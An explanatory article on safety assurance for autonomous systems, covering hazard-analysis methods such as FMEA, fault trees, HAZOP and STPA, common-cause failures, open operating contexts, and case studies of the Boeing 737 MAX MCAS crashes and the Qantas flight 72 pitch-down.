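# Assuring autonomous systems when other automatic components fail or the environment breaks design assumptions

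## What safety analysis assumes, and the two ways the assumptions fail

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that gives people good reason to believe a machine will rarely or never cause certain kinds of harm. Railways, airliners and nuclear plants have long depended on it, and driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and mobile robots now need it too. These newer machines are autonomous systems, which *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander et al., 2026) defines as systems that can make decisions without direct human control.

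For a safety engineer, the main difference with autonomous systems is that they lack a human operator. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 report for NASA by Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, explains that assurance in aviation currently relies on the automatic function handing control to a human such as the pilot. Without the pilot, the automation has to cope alone. Human operators also make many decisions that nobody specified in advance. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of a drive from York to London, where a human driver fills in the details on the way but an autonomous car has to make those decisions itself.

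An autonomous system also depends on many other machines. A driverless car needs its own cameras and computers, and it may need satellite positioning, a phone network and traffic lights that have power. Any automatic component whose output or behaviour the car depends on is a neighbouring system, whether it is inside or outside the car. Engineers cannot analyse everything, so they assume, for example, that the camera delivers either a current image or a fault signal and that the rain stays below a certain intensity. A statement like these about neighbouring systems or surroundings is a design assumption, and the safety analysis applies only while it holds.

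### Terms

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives figures for "very rarely". One claim might allow a failure in a million demands, but the typical figure for critical machinery under computer control is below one in a billion. Testing alone cannot establish the stricter figure. If a machine fails once in a billion demands on average, a billion trials still have about a 37% chance of showing no failure. So engineers also have to reason about how the machine works and how it might go wrong.

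*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) supplies the standard definitions of failure, error and fault. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. If a solder joint cracks in a car's wheel-speed sensor, the crack is a fault, the wrong voltage inside the sensor is an error, and the wrong speed the sensor sends out is a failure. For the braking computer, that failure is an external fault, which puts a wrong number in memory (an error) and perhaps makes the brakes release when they should grip (a failure). Many errors never cause a failure, because a computer that compares several readings can discard the bad one.

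Avizienis and colleagues count a service as failed when it violates its specification or when it meets a specification that describes the job badly. The second case matters because a fair number of accidents involve machines that did exactly what their specifications required.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A car going too fast to stop within the range of its sensors is in a hazardous state even on an empty road. If a pedestrian is in the road, the car may hit them.

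The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which a system's makers intend it to operate by itself. The ISO (2023) standard covers static and dynamic attributes, so an ODD can specify weather and traffic as well as road type.

When a vehicle cannot complete its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. It gives breakdowns and departure from the ODD as reasons for needing one. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous. The end states in draft UN guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway may satisfy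 the definition, though its occupants could still be in danger.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which has a safety-case approach at its core, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring performance after the vehicles go into service (UN News, 2026).

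### Failed neighbours and unforeseen surroundings

Design assumptions can fail because a neighbouring system fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the lithium-ion batteries that malfunctioned on Boeing 787 airliners in 2013. The aircraft's smoke-clearing system worked by opening and closing certain valves. When a battery malfunctioned, the unit that powered this system also shut down. Without power, the valves could not move, and the smoke had no effective way out of the cabin and the battery compartment. Nothing in the account suggests a defect in the valves themselves.

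Assumptions can also fail when nothing has broken. In another of the handbook's examples, a rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on the local ferries, the devices detected the ferries' motion and disabled every rental car. Ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices worked as intended, but their designers had treated any movement with the engine off as a sign of theft. Road-vehicle engineers call such a design limit a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it (here, the ferry's motion) a triggering condition.

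Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar distinction between component failures and system failures, in which parts that work correctly interact in ways that nobody anticipated. They trace many system failures to analysts drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. The ferries fit this explanation well, since an analysis of the car alone leaves out the ferry. They also caution that machine-learned components are currently unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failures.

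A component can fail at the same time as the environment breaks a design assumption, and weather is a common reason. An airliner's thrust reversers redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft after touchdown, and they are dangerous in flight. Software therefore locks them out until there is evidence of a landing, including weight on the wheels and wheel speed. In one accident that Leveson and Thomas describe, the runway was so wet that the wheels skimmed over the water. The evidence of landing did not appear, so the pilots could not engage the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. A sensor that correctly measures the speed of a skimming wheel is undamaged, but it has in effect failed for the lockout software, which needs its reading to detect a landing. A spare sensor on the next wheel could easily have met the same water.

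### Four ways of looking for hazards

That lockout makes a convenient specimen for the four methods that engineers most often bring to such a design.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. The analyst lists every component and the ways each can fail, then traces each failure to its effect on the whole machine. Most versions then rank the rows by severity and likelihood so that designers can deal with the worst. For the lockout, one row might be "wheel-speed sensor reads zero while the wheel turns", with the effect "reversers unavailable on landing". FMEA has no natural row for a sensor that correctly reads zero because the wheel has stopped turning, since it assumes that a part has to fail before anything bad happens. It also takes failures mostly one at a time, so it is weak on combinations.

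A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from the hazard, say "aircraft on the runway with reversers locked", and identifies its direct causes, then the causes of those, and so on down to basic events for which failure rates exist. An OR gate joins causes that each suffice alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. When probabilities are small, the analyst estimates the probability of the hazard by adding across OR gates and multiplying across AND gates. The tree handles combinations of causes well, but it contains only the causes that somebody thought of, and the multiplication is valid only if the events are independent. Leveson and Thomas also object that the arithmetic treats failures as random events with stable rates, which does not describe how software or people behave. A software design error produces the same wrong output every time the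 same conditions recur.

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, came out of the chemical industry. A team takes each point in the design, states what should happen there, and combines that intention with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "late" and "other than". For every deviation that makes sense, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The procedure can produce a deviation such as "less wheel rotation than expected after touchdown", and a pilot on the team might well suggest standing water as the cause. HAZOP can therefore find hazards that don't involve a broken part. However, its results depend heavily on who attends, and it measures every deviation against the design intention. If that intention is mistaken, as with the anti-theft device, the team can work through all the guidewords, find each safeguard in place, and still miss the hazard.

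System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest of the four and treats safety as a problem of control. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps. The analysts define the losses and hazards and draw the system boundary; they model the control structure, meaning who or what commands what and with which feedback; they identify unsafe control actions; and they work out the scenarios that could lead to them. A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

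- the controller does not give a command that safety requires;
- it gives a command that creates a hazard;
- it gives the command too early, too late or out of order;
- it stops the command too soon or applies it too long.

The analyst does not have to assume that any part has failed. For the lockout, "software does not release the reversers when the aircraft is on the ground" is an unsafe control action. The analyst then asks how the controller's process model, its internal picture of what it controls, could be wrong at that moment. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* reports that accidents often involve an incorrect process model.

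The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson and Thomas also recount, is well suited to STPA. Sensors on the landing legs were meant to trigger engine shutdown at touchdown. Engineers knew the sensors would also produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software engineers had started the touchdown-sensing function early to even out the load on the processor, so it was running when the false signals came, and it shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In STPA terms, the software gave the shutdown command too early because its process model was wrong. An alert analyst could have found the same problem through an FMEA row for a false touchdown signal, but FMEA does little to prompt that row when the sensor is behaving normally.

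Leveson and Thomas claim that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that the older methods found, plus many more, for much less time and money. Leveson originated the method, and the handbook supports this claim by citing presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops, so this evidence deserves somewhat less weight. Bloomfield and Rushby cite outside support from Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to police-style face recognition, and found hazards in both that nobody had recognised before. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and it can examine only the controllers and feedback paths that the analysts put in the diagram.

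### Two sensors that share a cause

The independence assumption inside a fault tree deserves a worked example, because so much rests on it. Suppose a machine has two sensors and can manage with either one. Each fails with probability 1 in 10,000 in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both in the same hour is

(1/10,000) × (1/10,000) = 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both sensors at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply, the same software bug or the same sheet of water. When one cause disables several supposedly independent parts, it is called a common-cause failure. These failures contribute 0.05 × 1/10,000, or 5 in a million, to the probability that both sensors fail. The remaining 95% of failures are independent and contribute (0.95/10,000)², or about 0.009 in a million. The total is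 about 5 in a million, roughly 500 times the first answer. The 5% is illustrative, and real shares vary with the design.

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run ten hours a day would have a double failure about once in 27 years without the shared cause, and once every 20 days with it.

A third sensor of the same kind would cut the independent figure to one in a trillion, but would leave the 5 in a million almost unchanged if the shared cause disables all three. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would lower the 5 in a million only tenfold if the 5% share stays the same. Even a share of 1 in 10,000 would double the independent estimate. It is usually better to reduce the share of failures that have a shared cause, by using separate power supplies and sensors that work on different physical principles, although fog can degrade a camera and a laser scanner together.

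The 787 batteries show how wrong such estimates can be. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. A battery malfunction also produced smoke and cut the power needed to clear it, so the same fault caused the hazard and disabled its safeguard. Hawkins and colleagues therefore expect engineers to look for common causes throughout development, at every level of the design.

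### Open contexts

Somebody has to list the possible causes of harm before anyone can calculate with them. For a closed railway or a factory floor, the list is long but can plausibly be finished. The University of York's *Closing the gaps* (2022) describes such environments as relatively controlled. For a public street, the list may never be complete. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch uses the term "open context" for an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time, because it is too complex and unpredictable or keeps changing.

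*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) explains why no list of hazards for an open context, such as a street, can be complete. A street has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so every description leaves some out, and someone has to judge which are relevant. That judgement depends on the car. Metal structures may matter to a car with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant until the designers add a thermal sensor or heat disturbs another component. Engineers therefore cannot reuse one hazard list for "city driving" for every car, and they have to reconsider what is relevant when a car's sensors change.

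The machine and its purpose are also hard to describe completely. A complex system's behaviour arises from how its parts interact, and may differ from what its builders expect. People can usually say what a car should do in a particular situation, but nobody can go through every situation, so the written requirements stay abstract and leave room for interpretation. The street also keeps changing after the car goes on sale. Poddey and colleagues conclude that a system can pass every check against its specification and still misbehave, because the specification rests on assumptions that people made, often without noticing, when they simplified the world into written requirements.

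More test driving does not make up for the missing list of road characteristics that matter. A statistical argument from test miles works only if those miles represent future driving, and judging whether they do requires the same list.

Infinitely many characteristics need not mean infinitely many hazards. Most of what varies on a street, such as the colour of the shopfronts, makes no difference to a competent driver or machine, which is a large part of why driverless cars work at all. Poddey and colleagues aim for a system without unreasonable risk, not a perfect one, but nobody knows how much the list has missed. The same limit applies to STPA. Leveson and Thomas say that it can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development, and it may well find some, but no method can certify that none remain.

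Burton advises starting with a restricted set of scenarios and widening it as experience accumulates. He acknowledges that each restriction on light or weather adds a condition that the car has to measure, and that if a human driver is the fallback, tighter limits mean more frequent handovers, which are themselves risky. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which would allow more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete. This still falls short of a complete list, so Hawkins and colleagues ask for two arguments in a safety case, one for operation inside the defined context and one for when the system is outside it.

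## Boeing 737 MAX: one failed sensor and an automatic function that trusted it

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner was an automatic function, not an autonomous system. It moved one control surface under fixed conditions while the aircraft was flown by pilots, who could override it. It is a useful first case because investigators have published its safety analysis in unusual detail. Boeing's engineers had listed the hazard that later destroyed two aircraft and killed 346 people, but they judged that pilots would deal with it. The main problem therefore differed from the one with city streets, where the list of hazards is incomplete.

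### From one vane to a dive

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose. Its engines are larger than the previous 737's, and Boeing found during design that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable tail surface that sets the aircraft's nose-up or nose-down balance (its trim).

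The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original MCAS logic in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS trimmed the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the reading from either vane exceeded a threshold. It did not compare the two vanes' readings. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later.

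On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack vane of Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. As the nose lifted for takeoff from Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. The aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, so the captain's readings of both differed from the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS started again. MCAS paused for almost two minutes while the flaps were out, then trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, add in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation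 Report* (2019) that the captain handed control to the first officer near the end without telling him that the aircraft needed constant nose-up trim.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, soon after leaving Addis Ababa. Its left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one, and the same warnings followed. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS movement. After the second, the crew used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. The aircraft was still nose-heavy, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief trim inputs from the pilots, which suggests that the switches were back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again and the aircraft began its final dive.

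KNKT traced the Lion Air reading to a replacement sensor, misaligned by about 21 degrees, that an engineer in Denpasar had fitted the day before. The installation test should have exposed the fault. When the NTSB and Boeing later ran that test on a sensor set 33 degrees off, the sensor did not pass. KNKT could not establish that the Denpasar test had succeeded, and the photographs the engineer offered as evidence showed a different aircraft.

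Investigators still disagree about why the Ethiopian vane failed. The Ethiopian bureau, the EAIB, blamed an electrical problem in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), according to AIN's *NTSB Finds More Problems with Final Report on ET Max Crash* (2023). The NTSB replied that the vane broke off when it hit a foreign object, most likely a bird, and that the EAIB had left out the evidence for this. It also said the EAIB's finding that crews lacked documentation on MCAS was misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash. French investigators joined the criticism in January 2023, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* faulted the EAIB report for neglecting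 how the crew performed.

Both sides agree that a false reading triggered MCAS, but their dispute matters more for estimating how often that would happen. A failure rate based on worn or broken electronics leaves out bird strikes and repairs that leave the sensor misaligned, which would give MCAS the same kind of false reading.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

Aircraft makers begin a safety analysis with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers ask what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly, and assign each outcome to a severity class. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the maker must produce. The table gives the top three classes as the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) now defines them, with the figures engineers customarily attach to the FAA's words. A lower class, "minor", covers slight effects.

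| Class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Customary limit per flight hour | Can a single failure be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or significantly more work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | Yes, if it is rare enough |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a workload so heavy that nobody can rely on the crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | Yes, if it is rare enough |
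| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion | No |

KNKT gives one in ten million for "major", but it takes that figure from an older FAA circular that had no separate hazardous class.

Boeing assessed MCAS with pilots in a flight simulator in late 2012, when the system could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It rated an uncommanded movement to that limit as "major" in normal flight. In March 2016, Boeing decided that MCAS also had to improve handling near the stall at low speed, and it raised the limit at low Mach numbers to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. The limit at high Mach numbers rose only to 0.65 degrees.

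The hazard class stayed the same. In the simulator, the larger movement at low speed was rated only "minor". The high-speed case had always been more severe, and its limit had barely changed, so Boeing kept the old result. This reasoning is sensible for a single movement, because a given tail deflection produces less force at lower airspeed. But the limit applied to each activation separately. If the false reading persisted and the pilots trimmed back only a little, MCAS could add up to another 2.5 degrees, and then do so again, so there was no real limit on the total.

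A "major" rating also allowed the design to rely on a single vane, provided that the vane failed rarely enough, because only a catastrophic rating rules out a single failure as the cause. AirInsight quotes KNKT's conclusion that the rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. A more rigorous analysis would have included work such as tracing a false vane reading through every system that used it.

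The simulator tests also left out the other effects of a failed sensor. Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer directly, at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it, and watched how pilots responded. Boeing told the NTSB that it was interested in the pilots' response regardless of the cause. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop, but they had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings, all of which a false vane reading would have produced. This omission matters to the hazard rating because the industry's definition of "hazardous" already included a workload under which a crew could not be relied upon. If the test pilots had struggled with the full set of warnings, Boeing might have had to move the hazard up a class. A catastrophic rating would have required a second sensor.

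### What the pilots were worth

The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without a special procedure or exceptional skill. It also assumed they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and, if the movement continued, would treat it as a runaway stabilizer and follow the memorised procedure, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing made these assumptions for all its aircraft, and FAA guidance allowed them.

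A rough calculation shows how reliable the pilots were assumed to be. Suppose that a vane gives a badly false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and that the result is fatal unless the pilots deal with it. To keep such accidents to one in a billion flight hours, pilots could fail only once in 10,000 times. A simulator session with a handful of pilots cannot demonstrate that. The vane figure is illustrative, but the service record is hard to reconcile with pilots being anywhere near that reliable. Investigators describe three 737 MAX flights on which a false vane reading set off MCAS, and two of them crashed. If crews failed independently once in 10,000 times, the chance of two or more crashes in three such flights would be about 3 in 100 million.

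Multiplying the two probabilities also repeats the mistake from the example of two sensors that share a cause. The pilots were meant to be an independent safeguard against MCAS, but the same vane failure that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker and corrupted the captain's instruments, which made the hazard harder for the pilots to recognise.

The day before the accident, Lion Air 043 flew the same aircraft with the same sensor and landed safely. Its crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed either. MCAS trimmed the nose down several times before they noticed a pattern, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had to warn them that the aircraft was diving. The captain then used the cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it for the rest of the flight. He flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still active. He logged the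 disagreeing airspeed and altitude but not the stick shaker or the runaway trim, so the maintenance engineer did not learn of the most alarming symptoms.

Boeing's records, which KNKT reproduces, list 26 flights of older 737s from 2001 to 2018 on which the stick shaker went off. In 25 of these the crew turned back, diverted or carried on to the destination, and in one their decision is unknown. Crews could usually handle a false stall warning on these older models, which had no MCAS. On the MAX, Boeing let the same false reading also trigger MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer.

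KNKT, in a passage reproduced by Aviation Safety Network, lists weaknesses in the Lion Air crew's manual flying, checklist work and communication among the contributing factors, and notes that the same weaknesses had appeared in training. One can therefore argue that a better crew would have coped. The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions and cited the general principle that designers should limit the consequences of human error. The NTSB's approach seems better for a safety analysis, which has to hold for the crews who will fly the aircraft, including those performing below their usual standard.

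In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to require Boeing and the makers of all other US-certified airliners to redo assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering every alert that could accompany the failure. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators of the problem, develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations concerned cockpit systems that show a crew which of many alerts to deal with first. The difficulty of predicting pilot error was already known. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint FAA and industry study that found no available method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

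### The same credit in cars

Carmakers also count on the driver when they assess hazards. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, for how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and for controllability, meaning how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. In class C1, at least 99% of drivers could cope. In C2 the figure is at least 90%, and in C3 it is lower than that. Together the ratings set an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. For a potentially fatal event in everyday driving, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B, so a claim that nearly every driver would cope lowers the required level by two.

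Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that this credit no longer applies when there is no driver to catch the failure, so engineers should assume C3. A function that needed level B with a driver may need level D without one, even if its own design has not changed. The standard also counts other people's reactions, so a manufacturer could in principle claim that a pedestrian would jump out of the way, but few assessors would be happy with that as the main protection. Remote staff are a poor substitute for a driver when a hazard develops in seconds.

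MCAS supports a stronger claim than Koopman's in one respect. Both flights had two trained pilots in their seats, and Boeing had still greatly overestimated how well pilots would handle a failure.

### The redesign and the rules since

Boeing changed three things in MCAS before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from both vanes and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted. The readings differed by far more than that on both accident flights. MCAS also activates only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and it can never trim further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. These last two changes would help even if the comparison failed, for example because both vanes gave the same wrong value.

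Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. This is enough for MCAS, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it and the safe response is to switch it off. A function that has to keep working needs a way to choose between the readings, such as a vote among three sensors.

The FAA's rule on system safety assessments took effect on 26 September 2024. It requires that catastrophic conditions be extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause one. It also sets tighter limits on latent failures, which stay hidden until a second failure exposes them. Much of the rule comes from working groups that finished by 2010, years before the MCAS accidents. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, and none is among the seven from 2019. However, one of the four, which followed the 787 battery failures, is that manufacturers should identify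 and justify the assumptions in their assessments of new technology.

The ban on single failures would not by itself have ruled out the original MCAS, because it applies to conditions rated catastrophic and Boeing had rated this one major. The new rule also requires aircraft to give crews the information to correct an unsafe condition "in a timely manner", which comes closer to addressing what went wrong. How the FAA will judge assumptions about reaction times depends on its guidance, which Sean Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to revise by the end of 2025.

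The US Congress has imposed further requirements on the 737 MAX alone. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that every 737 MAX must eventually have a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which calculates the angle from other measurements, and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings. The synthetic system gives the aircraft an estimate that does not depend on either vane alone, and the shutoff would let a crew silence a false stick shaker. Newly built aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA approves the 737-10, the largest model, and aircraft already in service must have them starting three years after. As of December 2025, the FAA had not approved the 737-10, so neither period had started.

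### Would STPA have found it?

STPA, the control-based method of hazard analysis, arguably suits MCAS. Its handbook came out in March 2018, seven months before the Lion Air crash, so nobody tailored its questions to the accidents. The analyst would list "MCAS trims the nose down when the angle of attack is not high" as an unsafe control action and then ask what could give MCAS false information about the aircraft. The obvious answer is a false reading from the single vane that supplied the angle of attack.

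An FMEA with a row for "vane reads high" would also find this, and Boeing had already considered uncommanded MCAS movement. STPA's advantage is that it also treats the pilots as controllers, who can misunderstand what the aircraft is doing. "The crew does not use the cutout switches when MCAS keeps trimming down" becomes an unsafe control action, and the analyst has to ask what the crew can see and hear at that moment. If the diagram shows the same vane feeding MCAS, the stick shaker and the airspeed display, the analyst can see that one bad reading could trigger MCAS while also giving the crew a false stall warning and a wrong airspeed.

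The diagram might not have shown that. Boeing built MCAS as an extension of an existing trim function, and a team responsible for trim could reasonably have drawn the stabilizer, the trim wheel and the switches and left stall warning to somebody else. Boeing's simulator tests had much the same scope. Because STPA produces no probabilities, a team could also have recorded the confused crew as a scenario, noted that the runaway-stabilizer procedure covered it and taken no further action. FAA guidance would have supported that decision.

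Knowing how the flights ended makes the right diagram look obvious. A fair test would give the 2016 design documents to analysts who had never heard of MCAS, but such analysts would be hard to find now. The evidence supports only a limited judgement. STPA would probably have prompted a written question about the combined warnings, but it would have been much less likely to change the "major" rating. Boeing could have learned more from a small change to its own simulator test. If the engineers had simulated a failed angle-of-attack vane instead of moving the stabilizer, the test pilots would have faced the stick shaker, disagreeing instruments and repeated trimming all at once.

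## Airbus pitch-downs of 2008 and 2025: when redundant computers pass on bad data

Engineers can avoid relying on one sensor, as MCAS did, by adding more sensors and computers, which they call redundancy. Airbus airliners have a great deal of it, including several computers that work out how far to move the control surfaces when the pilot moves a sidestick. Yet on an A330 in 2008 and an A320 in 2025, the nose dropped in smooth air without any command from the pilots. Investigators have reconstructed the 2008 event to within a fraction of a second and are still working on the 2025 one.

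### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) traced the trouble to one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units, which supply other systems with measurements such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. Shortly after 12:40 local time, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, among its correct ones. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew started receiving warnings of both stall and overspeed.

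Two minutes later, the elevators (the hinged surfaces on the tail) pitched the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but it had no effect for about two seconds. More than 60 passengers were sitting without their seat belts fastened, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it climbed back. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

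Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout the flight. Triple redundancy is supposed to handle one bad unit out of three, so the ATSB looked closely at how the flight control computers combined the three readings.

### The filter, step by step

For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three readings. The median is the middle value, so a single wild reading cannot drag it far. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors sit. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, and the median would follow them. Airbus therefore used the average of readings 1 and 2. A wild reading moves an average a long way, so the computers also ran a filter, which checked the readings 25 times a second:

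1. The computers found the median of the three readings and measured how far each reading was from it.
2. If a reading stayed too far from the median for more than one second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. If reading 1 or 2 strayed too far even briefly, they stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the hold ended, they took the current average of readings 1 and 2 for one sample. They did not compare it with the median or limit how far it could jump.
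5. They then returned to normal averaging, with a limit on how fast the result could change.

The weakness was in the fourth step. The values in the timeline below are the ones Airbus used to reproduce the first pitch-down in simulation. The true angle during that pitch-down was about 2.3 degrees.

| Time since first spike began | Reading from unit 1 | What the filter does | Angle the computers use |
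|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | 2.3° | Averages readings 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Jumps to a false value | Starts the 1.2-second hold | 2.3° (held) |
| Before 1 s | Returns to 2.3° | Keeps unit 1 in use, because the spike was short | 2.3° (held) |
| Just before 1.2 s | Jumps to 50.6° | Ignores the jump, because the hold is still running | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | Still 50.6° | Ends the hold and accepts the current average unchecked | 26° |
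| 1.2 to 1.6 s | Still 50.6° | Averages readings 1 and 2 | 26° |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | Limits the rate of change | Falls gradually to 2.3° |

A second spike got through the filter only if it was under way when the hold ended, 1.2 seconds after the first spike began. A half-second spike therefore had to begin between 0.7 and 1.2 seconds after the first one began. A second spike that began and ended during the hold had no effect, and one that began after the hold started a new hold. If a single spike lasted longer than a second, the computers stopped using the unit. Unit 1 sent many angle-of-attack spikes that day, and the filter removed almost all of them. The same unit had also failed this way in September 2006, when the crew had false stall warnings for half an hour but reported no effect on the flight path.

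Averaging also prevented a range check from catching the false reading. The computers checked the angle they finally used, and if it was outside −10 to +30 degrees, they switched to a simpler control mode without full stall protection. The false value of 50.6 degrees would have failed this check, but its average with the correct 2.3 degrees was about 26, which passed. At 26 degrees, two automatic protections acted together. The stall protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and another protection, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6.

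### What the spare computers did

The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers. Each computer has two channels with separate processors and power supplies. One channel calculates the commands, and the other repeats the calculation and compares the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, which protects against a coding mistake by either team. But both teams worked from the same flawed specification, so both channels had the same flaw and comparing them could not reveal it.

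The comparison did detect a brief disagreement between the two channels when the hold ended, because they sample their inputs at slightly different moments. The monitoring channel in computer 1 declared a fault, and control of the elevators passed to computer 2, which ran the same filter. During the second pitch-down computer 2 faulted as well, and the system dropped into its simpler mode. This disabled the stall protection, so only the 6-degree movement remained. The ATSB concluded that there was limited potential for more pitch-downs as large as the first. The fault detection thus reduced the harm, although it was responding to a timing difference and could not recognise a false angle of attack.

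### Why the analysis missed the pattern

Airbus originally gave the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, the older A320's angle-of-attack filter, which had no hold. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct reading from unit 1. Airbus then redesigned the filter to include the hold. It chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could manoeuvre on a remembered value. It also required the computers to take a fresh value at the end of each hold before starting another. This requirement was a sensible precaution against flying on old data, but it also let the second spike through.

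The safety assessment included the hazard of a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. Airbus rated it "hazardous", and the ATSB agreed with that rating after the accident. The engineers found only one possible cause, two units sending similar false values at the same time, and calculated its probability as below one in a billion per flight hour. They had also considered spikes from a single unit, but concluded that the filter could handle them.

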